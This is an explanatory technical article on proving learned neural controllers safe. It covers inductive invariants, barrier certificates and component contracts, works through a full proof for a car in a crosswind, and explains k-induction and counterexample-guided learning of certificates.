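# Proving learned controllers safe: from inductive bounds on components to guarantees for whole systems

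## Safety proofs by induction

A learned controller is a trained neural network that controls a physical system. It takes measurements, such as a car's position on the road, and outputs an action, such as a change of steering. Control engineers call the physical system the plant. In a safety proof, the plant is always a mathematical model, a set of rules that give the car's next condition from its present condition and the action. The controller and plant form a closed loop because each action changes the plant and therefore the next measurements, which the controller uses to compute its next action.

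Such controllers have worked well in applications from cooling towers at CERN to advisory systems for pilots, according to *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026). They are light enough to run in real time, and training can produce strategies that nobody knows how to write by hand. But training only raises a score. It doesn't guarantee the property we care about most, that the car will never leave the road.

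Mathematical induction can prove that a system stays safe however long it runs. To do so, we find a set of safe states that includes every state the system can start in and that no single step can leave.

### States, steps and the three conditions

A state is a list of values for everything in the model that can change. For a car in a crosswind, it might include the car's position and velocity, the wind speed and the latest sensor reading. A step takes the system from one state to the next. Several next states may be possible, in the car's case because the wind can shift by different amounts. A state is reachable if some sequence of steps leads to it from a starting state. A safety property is a statement that no bad state is reachable, for instance that the car is never off the road.

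The direct approach would be to work out all the reachable states and look for bad ones among them. For systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching this is undecidable in general, as Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, point out. An inductive proof avoids the problem by using a set that may be larger than the reachable one, so long as it meets three conditions:

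1. Every starting state is in the set (initiation).
2. No step from a state in the set leads out of it (consecution, or inductiveness).
3. The set contains no bad state.

A set that meets the first two conditions is an inductive invariant. The system starts in the set, and if it is in the set after n steps, it is still there after n + 1. Together with the third condition, this proves that the system is safe.

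Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, illustrate the conditions with a counter. Its state is a whole number s that starts at 0. If s is 3, the next value is 0; otherwise it is s + 1. The safety property is that s always stays between 0 and 3, and the candidate set is 0 ≤ s ≤ 3. The set contains the starting value 0. No step leaves the set, because 0, 1 and 2 lead to 1, 2 and 3, and 3 leads back to 0. The set contains no bad states, because the bad states are exactly the numbers outside it. These checks prove that s stays in the range however long the counter runs.

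The statement "s is not 5" is true of every reachable state but is not inductive. The number 4 satisfies it, and the rule takes 4 to 5. The counter never reaches 4, but the step condition covers every state in the candidate set, reachable or not, and that set includes 4.

Verification researchers call a state like 4 a counterexample to induction. *CIll* (2026), a paper on generating invariants with language models, explains that if a statement holds in all reachable states, every such counterexample must be unreachable, so the statement remains true when it is strengthened to exclude that state. Here, excluding 4 is enough. The only state that steps to 5 is 4, and no state steps to 4 because 3 goes back to 0. The statement "s is neither 4 nor 5" is therefore inductive, even though it allows values like 17 that never occur.

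With a real controller, the search usually takes longer, and finding a set that works can take most of the effort. The counter also shows that a system may be safe even if a candidate set fails the step condition.

### Where the method came from

The method began in program verification. Leroy's lecture on its beginnings, *How can we reason about software?* (2021), starts from papers by Alan Turing (1949), Robert Floyd (1967) and Tony Hoare (1969). In *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, Floyd attached a proposition to each connection in a program's flowchart. One must then show, for each command, that if control enters by a connection whose proposition is true, it leaves by a connection whose proposition is true. By induction on the number of commands executed, if the proposition at the program's entry is true at the start, every later proposition is true when control reaches it. Floyd, who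 credited the underlying ideas to Perlis and Gorn, observed that one proves termination, a global property of the flowchart, "by local arguments", just as one proves correctness. A physical plant moves continuously, so it has no next command to check. In *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004) gave control engineers a counterpart for systems that mix continuous motion with switching. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that is positive on every unsafe state, zero or negative on every starting state, and cannot go from zero or below to positive along any path the system can take. As with the counter, the proof does not require computing the reachable states.

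### Why simulation cannot replace the proof

Engineers usually test a controller by simulating it many times. This finds many faults but cannot prove that there are none, because a car or an aircraft has infinitely many possible starting states and simulations cover only finitely many of them, each for a limited time.

The best illustration is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. For an early prototype, researchers compressed a very large table of turn advisories into 45 small neural networks and evaluated the result on 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) instead divided all the near-collisions (less than 500 feet apart horizontally, with no vertical separation) into about 1.27 million groups and traced each group backwards, second by second, looking for a legitimate starting state.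 To make this feasible, they rounded the state of the two aircraft (positions, speeds and heading) to a grid and computed the networks' inputs from the rounded state. They then replayed any paths they found from a legitimate start to a near-collision on the original system, without the rounding.

Finding a near-collision usually took less than a minute, and the original networks produced it too. The assumptions favored the system, with perfect sensors, instant turns, and an intruder that only flies straight. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear when the advisories turned it back into the intruder's path.

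Bak and Tran then ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million simulations under the same assumptions. When the two aircraft flew at the same height, a batch contained about 17 near-collisions on average. When they began at different heights and lost their vertical separation, the average was 0.07, or about seven in 150 million runs, so a single batch would most likely contain none. The simulations also missed near-collisions at higher speeds. The system's own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second in these near-collisions, but the backward search found one at 964.

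If 1,000 independent random runs show no failure, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 runs in 1,000 would fail, provided the starting states are drawn in the same way. This statistical bound is useful, but it does not prove that the controller never fails.

Kresse and colleagues report a case that is harder to interpret. One of their car controllers showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 sampled runs, yet their analysis could not certify it and flagged a possible violation after three steps. The violation may be a rare event that sampling missed. It may equally be an artefact, since the analysis works with sets of states somewhat larger than the true ones, and the extra states can include unsafe ones that the car never reaches. Kresse and colleagues leave both explanations open, which seems right because a failure to certify means only that no proof exists yet.

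### Unlimited time and a fixed number of steps

A proof can cover every starting state and still hold for only a limited number of steps. Suppose we remove the counter's reset, so that it only climbs. A proof that it stays between 0 and 3 for the first three steps would be correct, but the counter reaches 4 on the fourth step.

Many automatic tools produce proofs of this limited kind. From the set of starting states, they compute a set that contains every state reachable in one step, then in two, and so on up to a chosen horizon. Each round makes the set slightly too large, and these errors accumulate, so after enough rounds the set may include a bad state even if the system is safe. Daggitt and colleagues note that such tools usually give guarantees only for bounded horizons, and that their performance falls quickly as the horizon grows. For a car in a crosswind, one would like a guarantee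 with no time limit. Daggitt and colleagues take one from older work on a hand-written controller: if the wind shifts by at most 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25, the car never leaves the road.

Step-by-step computation sometimes proves safety for all time too. If the set of states computed for the next step fits inside the set for the present step, no later step can lead anywhere new. Everything computed so far then forms an inductive invariant, and if it contains no bad states, the guarantee has no time limit. Kresse and colleagues allowed 200 steps for an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car behind the one in front, and every run met this condition within that limit. The model tracks only two quantities, distance and relative speed, so it is an easy case, but it shows that a certificate can cover more time than the steps a tool computes.

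### Splitting a system into components

The step condition is the difficult one to check because it involves the whole system at once. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) say this is why most inductive invariants are so large, since the formula must still hold after every step that any part of the system can take. They study protocols for distributed databases, but a neural network makes the check even harder, because programs that reason well about networks handle plants badly, and general-purpose logic solvers struggle with networks. When Zhou and Tripakis checked the step condition for the controller and plant together, the check exceeded its one-hour limit for every network larger than two layers of 56 neurons. When they split it into one check for the network and another for the plant, a network with two layers of 1,024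 neurons took seconds.

Splitting a system into components means stating precisely what each one needs from the others. A contract pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about the component that must hold whenever the assumption does. *Contracts for system design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and colleagues, 2018) presents contracts as a way to manage the complexity of large designs. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) gives a numerical example, an emergency-braking system with three components. A supervisor reads the distance to an obstacle and commands a speed, the vehicle responds, and a third component predicts the remaining clearance. The vehicle's contract assumes, among other things, that the commanded speed is between 0 and 6 metres per second, at most 3 when the supervisor calls for deceleration and exactly 0 when it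 calls for a stop. The contract guarantees that the vehicle's real speed at the next step will be within 0.5 metres per second of the command, but only when these assumptions hold.

The 0.5 is a local bound: a limit that one component provably respects, given stated limits on its inputs. The crosswind car shows how a local bound on a network can carry a guarantee for the whole system. Daggitt and colleagues require the following of the controller. Whenever the current and previous sensor readings are both within 3.25 of the centre of the road,

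|output + 2 × current reading − previous reading| < 1.25.

This concerns a single evaluation of the network and mentions neither wind nor time. The rest is arithmetic. In their model each new position is the old position plus the velocity plus the wind speed, and the controller's output adds to the velocity. Put two successive steps together and

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + output + wind shift.

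By the local bound, the output equals −2 × current reading + previous reading, plus a remainder smaller than 1.25. When we substitute this into the formula for the next position, the current and previous positions cancel, leaving twice the current sensor error (at most 0.5), the previous sensor error (at most 0.25), the remainder (less than 1.25) and the wind shift (at most 1). These add up to less than 3, so the next position is less than 3 units from the centre. A car in that position gives a reading within 3.25, as the local bound assumed, so the same argument applies to the next step.

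The bound on the network and the car's position depend on each other, but this circularity does not invalidate the proof because each step relies only on earlier ones. Components that depend on each other within the same instant need more careful rules. The arithmetic holds for any function that meets the bound, so an engineer who retrains the network only has to prove the bound again.

### Two senses of "correct by construction"

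People who write about these proofs often call a system "correct by construction", and they mean two quite different things by it.

One approach is for the designer to produce the controller and its proof together. The idea goes back to Edsger Dijkstra, who wanted programmers to derive a program from its specification instead of writing it first and verifying it later. Control engineers apply it by replacing the original model of the plant with a finite one and computing from that a controller that satisfies the specification. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) describes this procedure. The finished controller needs no separate proof, but the guarantee holds only if the required formal relation holds between the finite model and the original.

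In the other sense, only the last stage of the proof is automatic. Dardik and Kang prove a contract for each component by finding an inductive invariant for that component alone. System-wide safety then "follows by construction", because the local invariants together form an inductive invariant of the entire system. The proof does not depend on how the components were made. It can include a network trained in the ordinary way if someone proves the network's local bound, but the training does not ensure that the bound is true.

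## Stating the system, the safety property and the assumptions

The arithmetic for the crosswind car took the model of the car and the bound on its network as given. Someone has to write both down before a proof can start, and a mistake in writing them down can go undetected by every later check, because those checks are all about the model. The car is a good example because its system, safety property and assumptions can all be stated on one page.

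The problem is older than learned controllers. In *The use of a formal simulator to verify a simple real time control program*, Boyer, Green and Moore (1990) described a machine-produced proof that a hand-written program keeps a vehicle within three units of a straight course in a variable crosswind. They also proved that the vehicle returns to its course if the wind holds steady for at least four sampling intervals. Imandra, the company behind the proof tool of the same name, reworks the proof in a tutorial. In the tutorial's model, every quantity is an integer, the wind changes by −1, 0 or 1 at each step, and the controller receives only the signs of the present and previous positions, without error.

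In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) replaced the program with a neural network, allowed fractional values and gave the car an imperfect sensor. They kept the theorem about staying near the course but dropped the one about returning to it. They admit that the task is easy for a network and that theirs, with over 20,000 nodes, was "complete overkill".

### World, software and network

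Daggitt and colleagues write the closed loop as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the conventional software that calls it, and W is a model of the world in which the software runs. For the car, W models the road, the wind, the car's motion and sensor noise. S reads the sensor at fixed intervals, stores the previous reading, passes both readings to N and applies the result to the car's velocity. N takes these two numbers and returns one, a change in velocity.

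Staying on the road is a property of W(S(N)) as a whole, a point that Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda* makes at the outset. (Vehicle is the software that links this proof to a network verifier.) To prove it, one looks for a network specification, a condition on N alone, that makes two statements true:

1. The network N meets the specification.
2. For every function f that meets the specification, W(S(f)) is safe.

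The second statement doesn't mention the trained network, so an engineer can prove it before the network exists.

In practice a third proof is needed, because the safety argument is about metres but the network receives scaled numbers. Networks train best on inputs scaled to a standard range, so in the version by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, the software first converts each reading x, in metres, to (x + 4)/8, which turns the range from −4 to 4 into the range from 0 to 1. The third proof must show that a property proved of the scaled numbers implies the property in metres. This takes a line of algebra for the car, but nobody could write the scaled specification by hand for a network with tens of thousands of inputs. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for this link the "embedding gap". The third proof is necessary even for the car, because if the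 deployed software divided by 10 instead of 8, the other two proofs would still be correct, but the network would receive different numbers from those assumed in them.

### The car in equations

The state consists of the car's position p, measured from the centre of the road, its sideways velocity v, the wind speed w and the last sensor reading. In each step, four things happen in this order:

1. The wind shifts by some amount d, so the new w is w + d.
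2. The car moves, so the new p is p + v + the new w.
3. The sensor produces a reading x0, which is the new p plus an error.
4. The network receives x0 and the previous reading x1 and returns a number u. The new v is v + u.

The road is 6 wide, so the safety property is |p| ≤ 3 at every step. The proof also relies on the following facts, which must all be stated so that readers can check the guarantee against a real car.

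| To record | In the crosswind car |
|---|---|
| Dynamics | The four rules above, in that order |
| Starting states | p, v, w and the stored reading are all 0 |
| Disturbance limits | The wind shifts by at most 1 per step; its speed has no limit |
| Sensor error | At most 0.25 either way, at every step |
| Time step | One unit of time, with one call to the network per step |
| Range of network inputs | Both readings within 3.25 of the centre, before scaling |
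| Limits on steering | None; the velocity can change by any amount in one step |

The last row is easy to leave out because it records that there is no limit, but it is one of the less realistic entries.

### Why the position alone is not enough

The safety property, |p| ≤ 3, is not itself an inductive invariant, because it fails the step condition. A car with p = 3, v = 1 and w = 0 is still on the road, but if the wind doesn't change, its next position is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. The network can't prevent this, because it acts only after the car has moved.

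What makes this state bad is where the car is heading, so the invariant has to include that. Define

q = p + v + w.

The quantity q is the position the car will reach in the next step if the wind does not change. If the wind shifts by d, the new position is q + d. Since d is at most 1 in either direction, a car with |q| ≤ 2 is certain to be on the road one step later. The troublesome state has q = 4, and the extra condition excludes it.

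The hand-written controller needs the same information. Imandra's invariant is a list of 13 "good" states, each a pair of the position and the sum v + w. In every pair, the position is between −3 and 3 and the two numbers add up to between −2 and 2, so the list fits inside the set defined by |p| ≤ 3 and |q| ≤ 2.

Using q also lets us describe everything that matters about the car with p, q and the stored reading, without mentioning v or w separately. This helps because Daggitt and colleagues let both the wind speed and the car's velocity grow without limit. After n steps the wind may have any speed between −n and n. A tool that computes the reachable states one step at a time will therefore compute a wider range of wind speeds at every step, and it will never produce a guarantee for unlimited time. But a high wind does no harm if the car's velocity cancels it, and q depends only on their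 sum.

### Deriving the network specification

The network now has one job, which is to keep the new q between −2 and 2. The new q is the next position without the wind shift, so the earlier formula for the next position gives

new q = 2 × new p − old p + u.

Replace the two positions with the readings x0 and x1, which equal the positions plus errors e0 and e1, and this becomes

new q = (u + 2·x0 − x1) − 2·e0 + e1.

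The bracket contains only the network's inputs and output. The other two terms belong to the sensor and amount to at most 0.75. That leaves 1.25 for the bracket, which is where the network specification comes from: whenever x0 and x1 are both within 3.25 of the centre,

|u + 2·x0 − x1| < 1.25.

The car is at about x0 and has just moved by about x0 − x1. If nothing changed, it would move by the same amount again and end up at 2·x0 − x1. An output of −(2·x0 − x1) would bring it to the centre in the next step if the sensor were perfect and the wind steady. The specification allows the network's output to differ from this ideal by up to 1.25 either way. Suppose the wind rises by 1 in the first step, so that the car is at 1, and the sensor reads 1.25. The previous reading was 0, so the ideal output is −2.5 and anything between −3.75 and −1.25 is acceptable.

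This also shows why a network is more than this task needs. The one-line formula −2·x0 + x1 is itself a controller, and it meets the specification with the full margin of 1.25. Daggitt and colleagues suggest that a network would be more useful if the car also had points to pass through or regions to avoid. The safety theorem would stay the same, and the network's output could vary within the 1.25 margin to meet those other goals.

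The specification also allows a network whose output is always 1.2 above the ideal. In a steady wind with a perfect sensor, that network would keep the car 1.2 off centre forever. The specification therefore doesn't imply the second theorem of Boyer, Green and Moore, that the vehicle returns to its course.

### The induction in full

The invariant is the set of states for which three statements hold:

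- |p| ≤ 3;
- |q| ≤ 2;
- the stored reading is within 0.25 of p.

At the start every quantity is 0, so all three hold. Now take any state in the set and let one step happen.

The wind shifts the position by at most 1. The new position is q plus this shift, so it is at most 2 + 1 = 3 from the centre, and the first statement holds again.

The sensor errs by at most 0.25, so the new reading x0 is within 0.25 of the new position. This is the third statement for the new state. Since the new position is within 3 of the centre, x0 is within 3.25 of the centre. The previous reading x1 was within 0.25 of the old position, which was also within 3 of the centre, so x1 is within 3.25 too.

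Both inputs are in the range that the specification covers, so |u + 2·x0 − x1| is below 1.25. The new q is u + 2·x0 − x1 plus the sensor's contribution, which is at most 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 in size, so |q| stays below 1.25 + 0.75 = 2. This proves the second statement. Every step from a state in the set leads to another state in the set, and all of these states are on the road, so the car stays on the road for all time.

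The network's bound and the car's position depend on each other, but the order of the four rules keeps the argument from being circular. The car's next position depends on the current q and the wind, which are both fixed before the network receives its next reading. The network's output from that reading affects the position only in the step after that. The chain of dependencies therefore leads back to the starting state, where everything is 0 and no assumption is needed.

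In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) describe the general principle that two components may each rely on the other's guarantee, provided an induction, for example over time, makes the reasoning sound.

### An error budget

The road provides a budget of 3 units, which the sensor, network and wind share:

0.50 (new reading) + 0.25 (old reading) + 1.25 (network) + 1.00 (wind) = 3.00 (half the road).

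With letters in place of numbers, the condition is

3E + T + D ≤ R,

where E is the largest sensor error, T the network's tolerance, D the largest wind shift and R half the width of the road. The network specification must then hold for all readings within R + E. Daggitt and colleagues fix the sensor error at one value for every car. In a later case study, on drug dosing, they leave such quantities as parameters, and doing the same here shows what a designer can trade.

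The designer usually can't choose the road or the wind, which together leave 2 units for the sensor and network. The sensor is expensive in this budget because its error counts three times, twice through the new reading and once through the old one. A sensor that is accurate to 0.1 uses up only 0.3 and leaves the network 1.7. At 0.5 the sensor takes 1.5, and the network must come within 0.5 of the ideal output, over a slightly wider range of readings. If the error can reach two thirds of a unit, there is nothing left for the network. (What happens to a deployed car when its sensor turns out worse than assumed is a separate matter.)

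One can also start from the network. Suppose a verifier proves that a trained network's output is never more than 0.4 from the ideal output. That leaves 1.6 for the sensor, which allows a sensor error of about 0.53. But the readings can now be as far as 3.53 from the centre, so the verifier has to prove the 0.4 bound over that wider range before anyone buys the cheaper sensor.

The published budget leaves no safety margin. With the worst possible errors, a controller that only just meets the specification can bring the car arbitrarily close to the edge, and any effect missing from the model would then push it over. The model omits the car's width, for example, because it treats the car as a point. If the road is 6 metres wide and the car 2 metres, the car's centre has to stay within 2 metres of the middle of the road. The wind and the sensor take up 1.75 metres of that, so the network's tolerance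 falls from 1.25 metres to 0.25 metres. The proof has the same form, but the network has to meet a much stricter specification.

### Assumptions that are easy to miss

The starting state can vary more than the table shows, because the proof works from any state in the invariant. A car at rest in still air can start anywhere within 2 units of the centre. If it starts at 2.5, a single shift of the wind can put it at 3.5 before any output of the network can take effect.

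The initial value of the stored reading also matters. Programmers often set it to 0, which is harmless if the car starts at the centre. If the car starts at 2, this is equivalent to a sensor error of 2 in the old reading. A network that meets its specification can then produce a q of nearly −3.75, and in a steady wind the car leaves the road in the second step. The fault would be in the conventional software, so examining the network alone would not reveal it.

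The time step is harder to spot because it equals 1 and so disappears from the equations. Vehicle's tutorial gives the wind limit as 1 metre per second and the sensor error as 0.25 metres, but no time step. Suppose a step lasts h units of time instead of 1, and the wind can shift by 1 in each unit. In one step the wind shifts by up to h and pushes the car for a time h, so its share of the budget is h². At h = 1.5 this is 2.25, and the sensor error uses the remaining 0.75, which leaves nothing for the network.

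Running the loop faster leaves more room but changes the specification. At h = 0.5 the wind takes up only 0.25, but a change in velocity moves the car only half as far in a step, so the bracket becomes u/2 + 2·x0 − x1 and the ideal output doubles. If an engineer doubles the rate at which the software calls the network, hoping to make the car safer, the existing proof no longer applies.

The model also doesn't describe what happens between steps. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that continuous equations would describe the car better and that they use discrete steps for simplicity. If the car's sideways speed is constant during a step, this omission doesn't matter, because a car that is on the road at the start and end of the step stays on it in between. The model doesn't represent a gust that rises and dies away within one step.

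The plant model also puts no limit on u, the change in velocity that the steering must deliver. If the previous reading was −3.25 and the new one is 3.25, the car has apparently crossed the whole road in one step. The ideal output is then −9.75, and the specification requires a change in velocity of at least 8.5 in one step, which few cars could achieve. Reducing the network's tolerance helps, because a car that stays closer to the centre never produces such extreme readings. With a tolerance of 0.25, the position stays within 2 of the centre and the largest change is 7. But even a network that always gives the ideal output can need a change of 6 when wind and sensor errors combine badly. If the steering can't deliver that, the plant model needs a limit on u, and the proof needs a different invariant.

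Unlike the other entries in the table, the range of the network's inputs follows from the proof in the car's case. The induction shows that the readings stay within 3.25, so this doesn't have to be assumed. Some input ranges do have to be assumed. The drug-dosing network of Daggitt and colleagues chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin from five inputs: the current concentration of the drug and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. An induction like the car's shows that the concentration stays within its safe range, provided that the interval between doses is long enough for each dose to reach its peak. The specification also requires an age between 18 and 89 and a temperature between 36.5 and 40 degrees. No induction over doses can establish these facts about the patient, so the theorem assumes them and gives no guarantee for a patient of 90.

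Păsăreanu and colleagues propose run-time guards for such cases. A guard checks whether the inputs lie in the region the proof covers and takes a fail-safe action if they don't. The guard is then part of the conventional software S, and the proof must also cover its fail-safe action.

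## Finding an inductive bound for one component

A person found the crosswind car's invariant by noticing that q, the position the car is heading for, is more informative than velocity or wind alone. Most plants have no quantity that makes an invariant this easy to find, so the designer has to search for a bound. Designers usually work on one component at a time, such as a single vehicle with its controller, and treat everything outside it as a disturbance with stated limits.

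An engineer can write down a candidate bound from physical insight, which gives a short formula that others can read, but this rarely works beyond simple plants. A solver can fill in the coefficients of a polynomial, and a neural network can learn a bound from simulated states. Language models have also become good at guessing bounds. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose bounds for 105 benchmark systems and revise them after failed proof attempts, and they proved bounds for 81 of the systems. The proof doesn't depend on where the candidate came from, so the search can use any method as long as the check is rigorous.

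### The barrier conditions

Most of these methods look for a function instead of a set. A barrier certificate B gives every state x a number, and the candidate set consists of the states where B(x) ≤ 0. (Some authors reverse the sign.) If the system moves in steps and f(x) is the state after x, the conditions in discrete time are:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
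3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x)) ≤ 0.

These restate the three conditions of an inductive proof for the set where B is zero or negative. If a disturbance allows several next states, the third condition must hold for all of them.

Many tools replace the third condition with B(f(x)) ≤ B(x), so that B never rises. This is often easier to check, but some valid certificates fail it. For the crosswind car, let B be the largest of |p| − 3, |q| − 2 and |stored reading − p| − 0.25. This function is zero or negative exactly on the car's invariant, so it meets all three conditions. At the start its value is −0.25, and a single reading with the largest allowed error raises it to 0, so B fails the stricter condition even though the car is still safe.

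*Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) states the principle that B should be zero or negative on every reachable state and positive on every unsafe one. Nobody can check this directly without knowing the reachable states, so practical conditions, including those above, are stricter than safety requires.

In continuous time there is no next state, so the third condition has to concern the rate at which B changes. Suppose the state moves at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f(x) now stands for the plant's own motion and g(x)u for the effect of the control u. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use a condition that, with the sign convention above, reads

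∇B(x)·f(x) + min over allowed u of ∇B(x)·g(x)u ≤ −αB(x)

for every state with B(x) ≤ 0. Here ∇B is the gradient of B, the list of its slopes in each direction. The first term is the rate at which the plant's own motion raises B. The second is the most that an allowed control can do to lower it. The right-hand side is a speed limit. Deep inside the set B is very negative, so the limit is generous and B may rise. At the edge B is 0, so it may not rise any further. The positive number α sets how quickly the limit tightens on the way to the edge.

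The minimum shows only that some allowed control u would keep the system in the set. A trained network may not output that control, so proving the network safe requires replacing u with the network's own output. Cao and colleagues draw this distinction and check every certificate against one specific controller.

One of their examples is small enough to follow by hand. The plant is

rate of x₁ = x₂ + u₁
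rate of x₂ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂

with both controls limited to the range from −1 to 1. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2). The language model proposed the controls u₁ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₂ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²), together with a barrier that amounts to B = x₁² + x₂² − 1. The candidate set is therefore the disc of radius 1. It contains the starting states, and the nearest unsafe state is about 1.83 from the origin.

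To leave the disc, the state has to cross the unit circle, so it's enough to show that B is falling everywhere on that circle. The controls lower B there at a rate of at least 1. The cosine term can only lower it further, because 1 + cos x₁ is never negative. The remaining terms can raise B at a rate of at most 0.7. So B falls at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle, and no path leaves the disc.

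### Looking several steps ahead

Sometimes a bound is true and simple but fails the one-step check. For example, suppose a system has two numbers, x and y, and at each step the new x is the old y and the new y is half the old x. We want to prove |x| ≤ 1.

The bound |x| ≤ 1 isn't inductive, because the state x = 0, y = 10 satisfies it and the next x is 10. But the bound does pass a two-step check. Two steps after any state, x is exactly half of what it was, so if |x| ≤ 1 now, then |x| ≤ 1/2 two steps later, whatever y is.

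Because this induction advances two steps at a time, the bound at even steps depends on step 0 and the bound at odd steps depends on step 1. We therefore have to check the first two states separately. For example, a system that starts at x = 0, y = 10 passes the two-step check, but x is 10 at step 1. If every starting state has |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1, the first two states satisfy the bound, so it holds forever.

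The general method is called k-induction, and control engineers adopted it from hardware and software verification. We show that the bound holds in the first k states, and that whenever it holds in k consecutive states, it also holds in the next one. For the system above, ordinary induction would also work if we added |y| ≤ 1 to the bound. With k-induction we don't have to find that addition, but we do have to check several steps of the system at once.

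The short proof for the crosswind car, which did not use q, was in effect a two-step induction. It assumed that two successive positions were within 3 of the centre and that readings were accurate to 0.25, and showed that the next position was also within 3 of the centre.

Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, apply the idea to barrier certificates. They choose a small allowance ε and require the following:

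- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- B(x) > (k − 1)ε for every unsafe state.
- One step raises B by at most ε, from any state where B(x) ≤ (k − 1)ε.
- After k steps B is no higher than it was, from any state where B(x) ≤ 0.

The last condition keeps B at or below 0 at every k-th step. Between those steps, B can rise at most k − 1 times, by at most ε each time, so it never exceeds (k − 1)ε. The second condition requires B to be above that level in every unsafe state. When k = 1, these become the ordinary conditions.

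*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) recommends k-inductive certificates for cases where conventional ones fail to exist. For step-by-step systems, this can only mean that no conventional certificate of the chosen form exists. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) states the standard result that a system is safe if and only if it has a k-inductive certificate, for any k, including 1. For k = 1, a safe system has a certificate B that is 0 on every reachable state and 1 everywhere else. This function is useless in practice because constructing it requires knowing the reachable states. Looking further ahead allows simpler functions to serve as proofs, but the example shows that it doesn't make more systems provable in principle.

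### Learning a certificate from counterexamples

A neural network can represent a very wide range of functions, so it is a natural choice for B when nobody knows what shape B should have. The usual way to train one is counterexample-guided learning, which alternates between a learner and a verifier. In the version by Wooding and colleagues it works like this:

1. Sample states from the region of interest and compute where each one is after one step and after k steps.
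2. Train the network to reduce a loss, which adds up a penalty for each condition. A starting state adds to the loss if B is too high there, an unsafe state if B is too low, and any state if B rises too much after one step or k steps.
3. Write the trained network out as a formula and ask a logic solver whether any state in the whole region violates any of the conditions.
4. If the solver finds such a state, add it to the data and return to the first step. If the solver proves that there is none, the network is a certificate.

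In their main example, which has two state variables, they used k = 2, 1,000 sampled states and a network with a single layer of four nodes. The first candidate failed because its values were above 0 in part of the starting region and too low in one corner of the unsafe region. The solver, dReal, returned a counterexample. They added 20 points close to it and retrained, and dReal found no further violation. Another system, a polynomial one, took seven rounds.

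They then tested the finished certificate against the ordinary one-step conditions, and dReal found a violation. So this function needs the two-step conditions, though another function might meet the ordinary ones. The proof also concerns a model they reconstructed from a few successive, noise-free measurements, assuming that a given list of mathematical terms includes every term in the real dynamics.

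The loss can fall to zero in the second step while the certificate is still wrong. The loss measures violations only at the sampled states, but the conditions must hold at every state in a continuous region, and one violation is enough to break the induction. Suppose B violates a condition on one ten-thousandth of the region. A thousand random samples will miss that patch about nine times in ten, leaving the loss at zero. In ten dimensions a thousand samples are even less informative, because a grid with only two points along each axis has 1,024 points. A low but nonzero loss gives even less assurance, since an average over many states can hide a serious violation at a few.

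A quick search for counterexamples is still useful before the slower formal check. Cao and colleagues first test each candidate on sampled states, and state that passing this test guarantees nothing. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) search for violations by gradient ascent from many starting points, which finds them much faster than a solver does. When this search finds none, they still run a formal verifier over the region.

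The loop is not guaranteed to end. Li and colleagues, who train the controller and the certificate together, found that without a good starting point, counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them. They therefore first train a controller that mostly works, so that the counterexamples only have to correct details. Even so, *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that combining an imprecise learner with a formal verifier works on many different problems, though it acknowledges that the pairing is odd.

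If the verifier dReal reports that no violation exists, that is a proof. Its other answer means only that a slightly loosened version of the question has a solution, so the violation may not be real. Some published tools accept that second answer as a pass, or leave out a small zone around the target state where the conditions are hardest to check. Cao and colleagues ran five existing tools on 51 systems. The tools certified 19 of them by their own standards, but only 11 of those certificates met the exact conditions.

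### Polynomials and neural networks

The older approach uses sum-of-squares optimization to search for a polynomial B. A sum of squares can never be negative, so writing an expression in that form proves that it is at least zero. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² is never negative because it equals (x − y)² + y². The solver treats the coefficients of B as unknowns and looks for values that make each barrier condition a sum of squares. This approach is attractive because the search produces the certificate and its proof together, with no training loop.

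The method has several limits. It generally needs polynomial dynamics, so a cosine in the plant's dynamics has to be approximated. The search can miss a valid certificate because some polynomials that are never negative aren't sums of squares. The user also has to choose the certificate's degree in advance. Vertovec and colleagues use a two-variable benchmark that reportedly has no certificate of this kind below degree six, and a degree-six polynomial in ten variables has 8,008 coefficients. Finally, the solver works with rounded numbers. When Cao and colleagues rechecked seven certificates from a tool that trains polynomial networks and checks them with sums of squares, four failed.

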